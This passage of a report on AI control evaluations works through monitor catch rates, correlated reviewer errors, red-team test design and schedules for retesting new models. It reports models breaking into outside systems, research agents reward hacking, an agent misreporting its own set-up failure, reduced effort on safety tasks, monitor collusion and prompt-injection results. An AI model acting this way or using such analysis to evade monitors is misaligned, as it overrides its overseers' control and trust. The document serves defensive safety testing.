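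*0.85 flagged × 0.95 passed on × 0.90 recognised = 0.73*

With human reviewers alone it was 49%, and their workload would be less than half as large. But two errors in 45 are compatible with a true error rate of almost 15%, at which the AI reviewer would send the staff about 740 harmless tasks, more than they could handle. Detecting unsupported answers also differs from detecting attacks on a company. The multiplication assumes that the monitor, the AI reviewer and the human reviewers do not tend to miss the same attacks, and only a test of the combined protocol can check this.

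The result also depends on how much the reviewer reads. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a review panel that saw only the final submissions cleared 33 of 505 runs in which research agents had cheated, or 6.5%. Reading more of an agent's history helped but did not settle every case. If the reviewer is an AI, reading a longer history takes more computing instead of more staff, so the audit budget has to include both computing and staff.

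### OpenAI's figures for time and computing

OpenAI has published the clearest figures for such an arrangement. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), in March 2026 the company was using GPT-5.4 Thinking to read its internal coding agents' sessions after they ended and send suspicious ones to people. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a system with several stages, in which small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything concerning to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

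OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Even if everyone met these targets, a harmful run could therefore continue for about an hour after it was first flagged. Pausing it then may stop a slow attack, but not a quick data leak.

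OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored models, though the figure varies substantially between workloads. If the coding agent cost $100,000 a day to run, a similar monitoring system would add about $20,000 a day. At an assumed $100 an hour, 167 hours of human review would cost $16,700.

The 20% applies only to activity the system covers. In August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, and for every use of the more capable Astra with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose what share of its total computing this amounts to. The share matters because a monitor can't flag an attack in activity it doesn't cover. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging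 Face during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model because OpenAI had underestimated its capabilities.

A new model can change the cost of monitoring as well as the number of flags. Once the company has rebuilt the classifiers, their scores are on a new scale and the old threshold is meaningless. The later stages also become more expensive if the first stage passes on more harmless work. OpenAI has not published how the cost is split, but suppose the classifiers account for 5 of the 20 percentage points and the investigators for 15. If flags rose from 0.5% to 1.1% of tasks, the investigators' share would grow to about 34 points and the total to 39%. The company would have to pay nearly twice as much for monitoring or raise the threshold and accept a lower catch rate.

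## Testing the combined protocol

By this point the team has separate figures for the monitor, the reviewers and the response to alarms. Multiplying them gives a quick estimate of the catch rate, but the estimate is reliable only if the safeguards fail independently.

### Why the separate results can't simply be multiplied

In the example with shifted scores, the reset threshold left the monitor flagging 55% of attacks and missing 45%. Suppose the model needs three attempts to cause serious harm and the monitor has to miss all of them. If the misses are independent, the probability is

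*0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.09*

If all the misses have one cause, such as a kind of work the monitor can't interpret, an attack that gets past the monitor once will get past it every time, and the probability is then 45%.

Most real cases probably fall in between. Suppose the monitor misses every attack by one method in five and 31% of attacks by the other methods. The average miss rate is still 45%, but a model that sticks to one method gets through three times in a row 22% of the time. The red team can't tell these cases apart by testing single attempts, so it has to test whole series of attempts.

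Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All four happened in tests built by the same evaluation partner, and a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

The size and direction of the product's error depend on how the safeguards are combined. If two safeguards back each other up and each misses 20% of attacks, both miss 4% when their failures are independent and 20% when they miss the same attacks. In a chain, where the monitor must flag an attack before staff can stop it, the product is too high when each stage is weak where the other is strong. Suppose half the attacks are quick and half are slow. The monitor flags all the quick ones and 60% of the slow ones, while staff can stop 40% of the quick ones in time and all the slow ones. The averages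 are 80% and 70%, which multiply to 56%, but the protocol stops only 50% of attacks. If staff could instead stop all the quick attacks and 40% of the slow ones, the protocol would stop 62%.

Automated monitors and reviewers may well share blind spots. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models used as judges. The standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

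*10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5*

At the same correlation, a hundred judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A company that uses its own best models for both monitoring and review therefore has two reasons to expect shared errors. Using a different kind of judge may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a separate type of automated judge. These papers cover grading and test questions, so errors could be more or less correlated among monitors looking for attacks.

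Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the worse possibility that a misaligned monitoring model could collude with the model it watches. In the control evaluation it describes, a human red team therefore controls every untrusted model. If the company doesn't fully trust the coding agent's monitor, the red team should play both the monitor and the agent.

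### How the full test works

The company first freezes the settings, including the exact checkpoint, the agent's tools and permissions, the monitor, the suspicion threshold, the reviewers' instructions and working hours, and the alarm procedure. If an engineer changes any of them halfway through, the earlier and later trials will have tested different protocols, and the company can't pool the results.

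The attackers should not have helped tune the protocol. The company fitted the threshold to the first red team's attacks, so a good result against the same attacks would partly reflect that fitting. A second team writes new tasks, using full documentation of the safeguards and everything the first team learned about getting the new model to perform.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets similar conditions for testing safeguards that stop outside users from misusing an AI assistant. The test requests must represent the real danger, and the safeguards tested must be no stronger than those in use. Red team members must be more competent on average than the novices they represent, and have competitive resources and good incentives. The competence requirement is harder to meet in a control evaluation, where the red team represents the model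 itself and may have less skill than the model in some areas.

The second team then mixes its attacks with harmless tasks and runs them all in an isolated copy of the company's systems. The monitor scores every task, and flagged tasks enter the reviewers' normal queue without a label. If a reviewer raises an alarm, the staff on duty have to find the agent and stop it. The trial counts as a catch only if they do so before the harm occurs.

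A test that ends when the monitor raises an alarm could miss a serious weakness. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI incident report in which monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped. A test of only the monitor and the reviewer would have shown fast detection, even though an attack that needed one hour would have succeeded.

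Some safeguards may be worth testing separately. Clymer and colleagues do this with account bans, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts spends less time looking for weaknesses and produces more erratic results. In their main test, attackers learn when they would have lost an account and take a time penalty instead. The coding agent's red team could practise the same way, noting when staff would have stopped an attack but letting it continue in the isolated copy. The trials used to measure the catch rate should still end with the real response.

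People should judge whether each attack succeeded, because an attack that deceives an AI monitor may also deceive an AI judge, which would then record the attack as a failure. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of transcripts in which models had internet access. Staff found that set, which contained the fourth incident, in August while assembling material for METR. The judges of a control test have an easier task because the red team can tell them what it was trying to do. They can then check whether the data left the system or the flaw reached the finished program.

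### What a clean result supports

In the running example, a 72% catch rate would let about 84 attacks through in 300 trials. The test would measure the catch rate to within about five percentage points, enough to show that it exceeds the 65% the safety case requires. For the worst harms, such as the theft of customer data, the company relies mainly on permissions and hopes to see no successful attacks.

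A clean result still leaves some risk. If each trial succeeds with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for side effects that nobody in a trial has experienced, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

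By this rule, 300 clean trials support a bound of 1% and 3,000 support 0.1%. The next table assumes each trial lasts a day and the company runs 100 at once. It also gives the number of trials needed if one or two attacks succeed.

| Successful attacks | Trials for a 1% bound | Days | Trials for a 0.1% bound | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 1 | 475 | 5 | 4,750 | 48 |
| 2 | 630 | 7 | 6,300 | 63 |

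The company has to set the number of trials in advance, because if it keeps adding trials until the bound looks acceptable, the bound will be too low. If it repairs the protocol after a successful attack, it has to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different protocol.

The reviewers may limit the speed of testing more than the computers do. A hundred attacks a day would be noticeable in a queue of 500 reviews, and reviewers would soon expect them. At ten attacks a day, which is closer to normal conditions, 300 trials take 30 days and 3,000 take 300 days. The company could run most of the trials against only the permissions and other automatic barriers, but those trials would not test the reviewers.

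Repeated runs of the same attack also provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. Suppose the red team runs 20 attack plans 15 times each, for 300 trials. If every run of a plan has the same outcome, the team has only 20 independent trials and a bound of about 14%. If the correlation between runs of the same plan is 0.21, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 76 independent ones, and the bound is about 4%.

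*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also tells researchers to ask how thorough the search for side effects was. The same question applies to how thoroughly the judges of a control test look for successful attacks. If they notice only half of them, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ *n*. The company can measure how many they notice by giving them trials in which it knows the attack worked.

The bound applies to one attack, but a safety case usually concerns a whole deployment. If each attack has a 1% chance of success and staff shut the model down after its first blocked attack, the overall risk stays near 1%. If the barriers block attacks without alerting anyone, the model could try 100 times, with a 63% chance of at least one success.

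Most importantly, the bound covers only the kinds of attack that the red team tried. If the team tried four kinds and a fifth always works, the company would learn nothing about the fifth from three thousand clean trials of the first four. The fifth kind can't be dismissed as rare, because the formula assumes a random draw, while a model trying to succeed will choose the attack it judges most likely to work. *Missing data as data* explains that a count of zero is stronger evidence when the sample covers nearly the whole population. Nobody can list every possible attack, so after the first few hundred trials the company will probably learn more from trying a new kind of attack than from further repeats.

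### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had to pause an internal model designed for long tasks and rebuild its safeguards after limited use revealed failures that existing tests had missed. According to OpenAI's account of 20 July 2026, earlier models usually stopped when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying. Many of the safeguards judged single actions, but a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to a result nobody would have approved.

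OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, built a monitor that follows whole sessions, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It then replayed a small set of past cases in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

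The replay tested whether the new safeguards worked on known failures. This is weaker evidence than a full test with fresh attacks, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to such incidents. The replays were also inexact, since the model's choices vary and OpenAI could not perfectly rebuild the original conditions. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or the length of the pause. Even 50 independent replays without a miss would have left an upper bound of about 6% on the miss rate.

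But the new evaluations did seem to reflect real behavior, since OpenAI found that when the model improved on them, it also behaved more safely in actual use. After restoring access, the company kept tuning the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. In a control evaluation, each such change would be a reason to recheck the catch rate.

### What restricted use adds and risks

Restricted use exposes the protocol to real tasks of realistic length, with users who change their minds and reviewers who have other work to do. The small number of users and the monitoring let OpenAI find the problem before it gave more people access.

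Ordinary use is a poor test of how well the protocol stops attacks, though, because it may contain none. Suppose the coding agent completes 3,500 tasks in its first restricted week, and reviewers read all of them and find no attack. If they missed nothing, the upper bound on the share of tasks with an attack is about 0.09%, which would still allow 86 attacks a day at 100,000 daily tasks. A hostile model might also behave well until it had wider permissions. The week can't replace the red team's trials, and the company should keep the permissions narrow until those trials are complete.

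Restricted use gives a hostile model a chance to attack, and it may also lead staff to depend on the model, which would make a pause more disruptive. Isolated tests also carry risk. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed, the tests were supposed to have no internet access, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. The coding agent's company should verify the isolation of its test systems separately before the red team tries its strongest attacks, because it can't rely on the protocol to contain attacks meant to test that protocol.

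### Outside review of the safety case

After the full test, the company updates the safety case and can ask outsiders to review it. Standards for these documents are still developing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

The table lists four reviews of safety arguments. None covers a complete control evaluation, so the times are only proxies.

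| Safety argument | What the reviewers could see | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public documents and some clarification of the main claim | Three months, with about four person-months of work |
| Anthropic's February 2026 report, section on automated research | The report, a non-public supplement and answers to questions | 52 days from start to final versions |
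| Anthropic's August 2026 report, section on misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the report | 67 days from the report's publication to the review's |
| Anthropic's August 2026 report, section on automated research | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | 83 days from the report's publication to the review's |

Six people, each working about one day a week, carried out the review described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised the developer's argument for being unusually explicit but found important gaps. They could not tell whether "the model" included its tools, long-term memory and guardrails, or which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use it. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers wrote their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

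They found that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the broader claim that it lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm in real use. They also disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. Another objection, which applies directly to control, is that AI systems may produce more work than people can review, and that reviewers get tired of alarms. A full test with real reviewers could answer this objection with measurements.

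The review took three months partly because the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. They had no analysis from the developer of how harm could occur, so they did their own. With closer contact, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing information before continuing. The four person-months covered only one round of comments.

METR reviewed Anthropic's February report more quickly and with more access. According to its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the work began on 6 March, METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and the final versions followed on 27 April. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. The evidence came mainly from a survey of 16 employees, in which the lowest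 option on the key question was a chance below 50%.

METR could still agree because it had tested the model itself, and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating research in a dangerous field. A newly trained model has no record of public use, so its reviewers would depend much more on the company's own tests, and gaps in those tests would matter more.

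Anthropic published its August report on the 14th and raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the misalignment argument into numbered claims, so a reviewer can object to one without rejecting the rest. It also includes a detailed appendix on monitoring and Claude's review of the assessment. Such a review is quick to obtain, but a model from the same developer is unlikely to be an independent check.

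Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the internal report, so they had to take its account of the monitoring tests largely on trust. The METR team that reviewed the section on automated research saw far more, but still could not settle whether the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR reported in its accompanying assessment that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it.

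Both companies now want outside evaluators to work more closely with their staff. Anthropic says these evaluators need expertise in how evaluations go wrong as well as financial independence from the company. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar work with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Evaluators who work this closely with a company could read the test plan before the first trial, so the company can add any important kind of attack they think the red team has left out. If they only raise the objection after 30 days of trials, the company may have to rerun many of them.

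## How far the work can be shortened without losing evidence

In the illustrative breakdown below, a complete rerun for the coding agent takes 60 working days, or twelve weeks, when the company does the stages one after another.

| Stage | Days | What it has to wait for | What could speed it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the test environments | 10 | The new agent's tools and permissions | Engineers and AI coding agents |
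| Elicitation | 25 | Working environments and a version of the model | Computing power for the runs, people and AI agents for the analysis |
| Calibrating the threshold | 5 | The new attacks and a sample of harmless work | Computing power |
| Full test | 10 | The final model, the new threshold and a frozen protocol | More reviewers, up to a point |
| Review | 10 | The results of the full test | Reviewers who already know the systems |

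The 25 days of elicitation allow eight three-day rounds and a final measurement. The full test runs 300 trials at 30 a day, so attacks make up at most 6% of the 500 tasks that reviewers read each day.

Computing power and AI agents could greatly shorten the first three stages, which take 40 days. The other 20 days depend mostly on people reading and responding at their normal pace. The total is therefore

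*total time = fixed part + (remaining part ÷ speed-up)*

If the 40 days of work run ten times faster and the other 20 days stay the same, the rerun takes 20 + 40 ÷ 10 = 24 days. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law and use it to describe how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

| Speed-up of the 40 days | Total days |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| 2 times | 40 |
| 5 times | 28 |
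| 10 times | 24 |
| Infinite | 20 |

Beyond a tenfold speed-up, the company can save only four more days this way, while halving the ten-day review would save five. To finish within ten days of the end of training, the company has to do much of the work before training ends.

### Work that can start before training ends

The company can repair the test environments before it has the new model. It could keep a permanent copy of its systems and update it whenever engineers change a tool or permission. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that copies built for remote evaluators are hard to keep accurate because a developer's internal systems change continuously. A company's own copy has the same problem. One engineer maintaining the copy half-time would spend about 30 days a quarter to save ten days of waiting per release. Rerunning a few old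 attacks each week would help reveal faults in the copy, such as a tool crash that makes an attack suddenly fail.

Besides the rule for ending elicitation, the company can agree in advance on matters such as the lowest acceptable catch rate, what counts as a successful attack, and who can block the model's use. This reduces arguments during the review.

Practising on earlier checkpoints shortens the work most. AISI has suggested testing during training once a model overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks, and the company could start elicitation at the same point. The red team would then repair its tools, write harder tasks and improve its instructions while training continued. This preparation is more likely to carry over to the final model than a success rate measured on an earlier checkpoint, because later training can change how the model behaves, as it did with Claude Mythos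 Preview.

The red team therefore has to confirm the result on the final model by running the same attack tasks, with the same set-up, on both the last practice checkpoint and the final model. Suppose 32% of attacks succeeded with the checkpoint. With about 360 independent runs on each version, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 42%. If it detects a rise, it has to return to elicitation, which takes three days a round. It also has to investigate a fall, because the tools may suit the checkpoint better than the final model.

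Outside evaluators could help at this stage too. Apollo Research argues that they can pool expertise on scheming across several developers, although a developer knows far more about its own training runs. Pooling works only if outside assessment of training becomes normal practice, because evaluators with access to only one company couldn't learn from several developers' cases.

### Evaluators already inside the company

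Embedded evaluators work inside a company, as METR's team does at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues argue that these evaluators can investigate incidents faster because they already know the systems and have access. The same advantages should shorten a rerun. Evaluators who have read the test plan and watched the trials would have much less to learn during the final review.

Embedded work can still take a long time. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic took eleven weeks, even though the evaluators had close access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 27 person-weeks, including about 15 staff interviews. The assessment did address a broader question than a catch rate.

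METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a much shorter visit to OpenAI, spending six days in July and August 2026 investigating how its models had behaved during the Hugging Face break-in. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

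Evaluators who are familiar with a company's systems can also find more problems, which lengthens a rerun. During its three-week pilot at Anthropic, METR found a monitoring flaw that it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Such a finding is worth a delay because the company would otherwise rely on a faulty monitor.

The company has to vet the evaluators and provide devices, workspaces and staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated liaison to reduce this effort. Few organisations are qualified to do the work, so embedding their staff in the company could leave fewer people for testing before release. The paper recommends continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A quarterly report could arrive too late for a decision about a particular model, so the evaluators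 would also have to give the company a shorter finding before each new model enters use.

### A ten-day schedule

With all this preparation, the company could plan the rerun as follows.

| Stage | Days before the final model | Days after |
|---|---|---|
| Test environments | 10 | 0 |
| Elicitation | 25 | 2 |
| Calibration | 5 | 1 |
| Full test | 5 (rehearsal) | 5 |
| Review | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 10 |

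The total rises from 60 days to 63 because the team repeats some work on the final model. About 35 of the 53 days of early work require a checkpoint, so a useful one has to exist seven weeks before training ends. If the company changes the model heavily in the last few weeks, the work on the checkpoint may be worth much less.

The plan also halves the length of the full test. To fit 300 trials into five days, the red team has to run 60 attacks a day, which could make up 12% of the reviewers' queue. Keeping the share at 6% would require twice as many reviewers that week. The company could keep the normal pace by running only 150 trials, but a clean result would then support an upper bound of 2% per attack instead of 1%.

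A rerun therefore takes 10 days if nothing goes wrong. One more round of elicitation brings it to 13 days. If the full test reveals a fault in the protocol, the company has to fix the protocol and repeat the test, so the rerun takes at least 15 days.

### Running more attempts at once

Parallel runs save time when the team can test several improvements at once. In the earlier elicitation example, the red team made one change per round and needed six rounds, or 18 days. After repairing the faulty tool, it could instead have tested the larger token budget, the new instructions, the worked examples and the better notes in four parallel sets of 200 runs, then combined the useful changes in a last round. In total, this would have taken four rounds, or 12 days, and 1,400 runs instead of 1,200.

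The saving requires enough computing capacity and enough people or AI agents to analyse 800 runs in one round. The team also can't run every round at once, because it may discover a problem with the model's notes only after repairing the tool that had been ending the runs early. Even with unlimited capacity, each round takes at least as long as its longest attack.

Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, makes a similar point about AI research as a whole. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises his argument that standard growth models wrongly assume researchers can divide their work without limit. In practice, people also have to coordinate the parts and combine them. A red team has to compare results and decide what to try next, which takes time no matter how many runs finish overnight.

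### Stopping runs early

In August 2026, AISI released optstop, a free tool that reduces the number of runs in an evaluation. Evaluators normally repeat every task a fixed number of times, even after the result is clear. During the test, optstop keeps recalculating a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true success rate. It stops the test when the interval is narrower than a width the evaluator chose, or when more runs barely narrow it. AISI applies these rules to repeats of a single task and to groups of tasks. If neither rule is met, the test runs to its planned length.

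*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested optstop in nine settings based on public benchmarks, each with about 2,000 planned trials. Every test ran to the end while optstop recorded where it would have stopped. With a target width of five percentage points, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. Scores at the stopping points differed from the full-test scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

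The savings averaged 95% for scores on a continuous scale but 73% for pass-or-fail results, because a single pass or fail gives less information than a continuous score. Control evaluations mostly produce pass-or-fail results, since an attack either succeeds or doesn't.

Savings are likely to be smaller still when successes are rare. An interval five points wide is precise enough for a success rate near 50%, but for a rare success it could run from almost 0% to 5%, and a safety case may depend on where in that range the true rate lies. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the actual interval has to be narrower than one point to meet a five-point target.

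None of the nine settings tested this safeguard, because the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch examined it separately in a simulation with a success rate near 1%:

| Setting | Runs used, of 2,000 | Runs saved | Estimated success rate (actual: 0.65%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 120 | 94% | 2.7% |
| Width multiplied by 5 | 910 | About 55% | 0.8% |

Still stricter settings used between 1,590 and 1,920 runs, a saving of only 4% to 20%, and made the estimate little more accurate.

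Many control evaluations need to measure even rarer events. An upper bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a successful attack, and early stopping can't reduce that number. It can only shorten a test that is failing. If the safety case requires 300 clean trials, for example, the test can end at the first successful attack.

The tool would also save little in the coding agent's elicitation rounds, which have 200 runs each. In Pilditch's tests, even the quickest pass-or-fail setting needed about 320 trials to reach the five-point target. The red team could accept a wider interval, but it might then miss a real improvement between rounds. If the team starts all 200 runs at once to save time, it has no later runs to cancel. Early stopping is most useful to a team that lacks the computing capacity to run everything in parallel.

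A fixed number of trials is safer for the final bound. In another of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. AISI recommends trying optstop on a completed evaluation, then using it only to report savings during a full run, before using it to stop anything. The company could try it on the previous model's data while the new model is still in training.

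### Automated red teams and graders

AI agents could write new attacks, repair test software, read transcripts and judge whether an attack succeeded. If they cut the analysis in each elicitation round from two days to half a day, eight rounds would take 12 days instead of 24. That saving is justified only if the agents find about as many faults and attacks as skilled people would.

In October, Epoch AI researchers Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* on how well models do the organisation's own work. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards set for human staff. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. Epoch had removed one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates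 that step.

In one of those tests, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low in an experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a finding about the models' abilities. This mistake would be serious in a control evaluation, because an automated red team that made it would report a weak attacker when its own set-up had caused the failures.

Newer models had not solved the problem a month later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

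In the earlier illustration, six rounds of elicitation raised the success rate from 12% to 44%, so an agent that accepted its first set-up would have missed most of the new model's skill. An AI grader that favours model-written attacks might also discard a strong human-written attack and keep a weaker one written by a model.

An automated red team may also learn to optimize for the grader's score. Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. The company can reduce this risk by grading facts, such as whether test data left the system, and by having people check a sample of attacks without knowing who or what wrote each one.

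A model might do worse at safety work than at other work. SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), an AI-written summary of an OpenAI report, reports a 40% drop in completed tasks when researchers presented the tasks as safety research. The company should therefore test an automated red team on systems with known weaknesses, and compare it with skilled people on some of the real tasks.

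These problems weaken the evidence from failed attacks much more than the evidence from successful ones. If an AI agent breaks through the protocol and a person confirms it, the company has found a real weakness, whatever the agent's faults. If the agent finds nothing, people still have to look for attacks before the company can rely on the result.

### Whether testing can keep pace with development

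A more hopeful argument is that AI will speed up testing as much as development. METR estimated in its October assessment that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

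Much of a rerun seems suited to the same tools, because repairing environments is programming and scoring a day's replayed tasks is data analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used most of its free tokens from Anthropic for data analysis. If Epoch's two rounds of tests are comparable, the improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 suggests that the weaknesses of today's agents may not last long.

Testing can fall behind model development even if AI speeds up both equally, because some of the testing can't go faster. Suppose the company releases a model every 90 working days and the rerun takes 60, of which only 40 can be sped up. If AI makes the whole release cycle and those 40 days more than 2.5 times as fast, the rerun will take longer than the release cycle.

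| Speed-up | Days between models | Days for a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 60 |
| 2 times | 45 | 40 |
| 2.5 times | 36 | 36 |
| 4 times | 22.5 | 30 |

If acceleration exceeds 2.5 times, the next model arrives before the company has finished testing the last one. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration were near 1.3 or near 3, a range that includes this limit. However, METR measured how fast capabilities improve, not how often a company releases models. Trammell's argument also implies that some parts of development are hard to speed up, so the table probably exaggerates the problem.

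Early preparation would help the company test each model in time, but it wouldn't reduce the total work. If a new model arrived every 22.5 days and each needed 63 days of preparation and testing, the company would need about three teams working on different models at once.

The company could also shrink the fixed part by letting AI systems do all the reviewing. Without human reviewers, the full test might take one day instead of ten, and testing would keep up with development that was up to about 4.5 times faster. But this would be a different protocol, and the company would first have to show that its AI reviewers did not miss the same things as the monitor.

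Releasing models less often would not remove the pressure entirely. If development speeds up while the interval between releases stays the same, each new model will differ more from the last. More of the old attack tasks will then be too easy, and the red team will probably need more rounds of elicitation to find out what the model can do.

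## Shortcuts that make the safety estimate wrong

A company that can't finish a rerun before it wants to use the model may be tempted to skip part of it. Outside testers face similar pressure. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that these testers get short testing windows and limited access because companies grant access voluntarily.

Some time-savers, such as reusing scoring rules that don't depend on the model, leave the safety estimate unaffected. The six shortcuts below change it, and most of them make the protocol look safer than it is. Fixed token budgets and evaluation awareness have the same effect when they hide part of a model's attack skill.

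### Replaying only the previous model's attacks

Replaying old attacks is quick because the red team skips elicitation and writes no new tasks. But it usually overestimates the catch rate, since the company tuned the protocol against those attacks and the new model may be able to produce better ones.

Adding a few new attacks helps little if the company reports only the average. Suppose the protocol catches 90% of old attacks and 60% of new ones, and one attack in ten is new. The test then gives

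*0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.87*

A hostile model would pick the attacks most likely to work, so the relevant catch rate is 60%. The company would expect 13% of attacks to get through, but 40% would.

The closest evidence comes from research on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which adjust to the defence. On one small model, the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. For a single defence, *SecOPD* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 28.9% on a fixed test and 94.0% against an attacker trained to beat that defence.

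Fixed attacks can also make the worse safeguard look better. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two defences on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. In one fixed test, 4.4% of attacks beat the first defence and 29.6% beat the second. Against an adaptive attacker, the figures were 57.4% and 37.0%. All these results concern outsiders attacking an agent, so the gap between fixed and adaptive results may be larger or smaller when the agent attacks its own company's safeguards.

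Testing just 20 new attacks and reporting the results separately would be enough to reveal an error as large as the one in the example. The protocol would catch about 12 of the 20. If its true catch rate were still 90%, it would catch 12 or fewer in less than one in a thousand such tests.

According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested its latest flagship model in September with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) from earlier tests and with new rounds of attacks from its latest automated attackers. Half the prompts in its fixed test came from an attacker that had produced none of the training data.

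### Testing an early checkpoint and releasing a later one

If the red team tests a checkpoint and doesn't confirm the result on the final model, the safety estimate can be too high or too low. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often successive versions of the open model OLMo 3 gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. The table compares the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and the final model.

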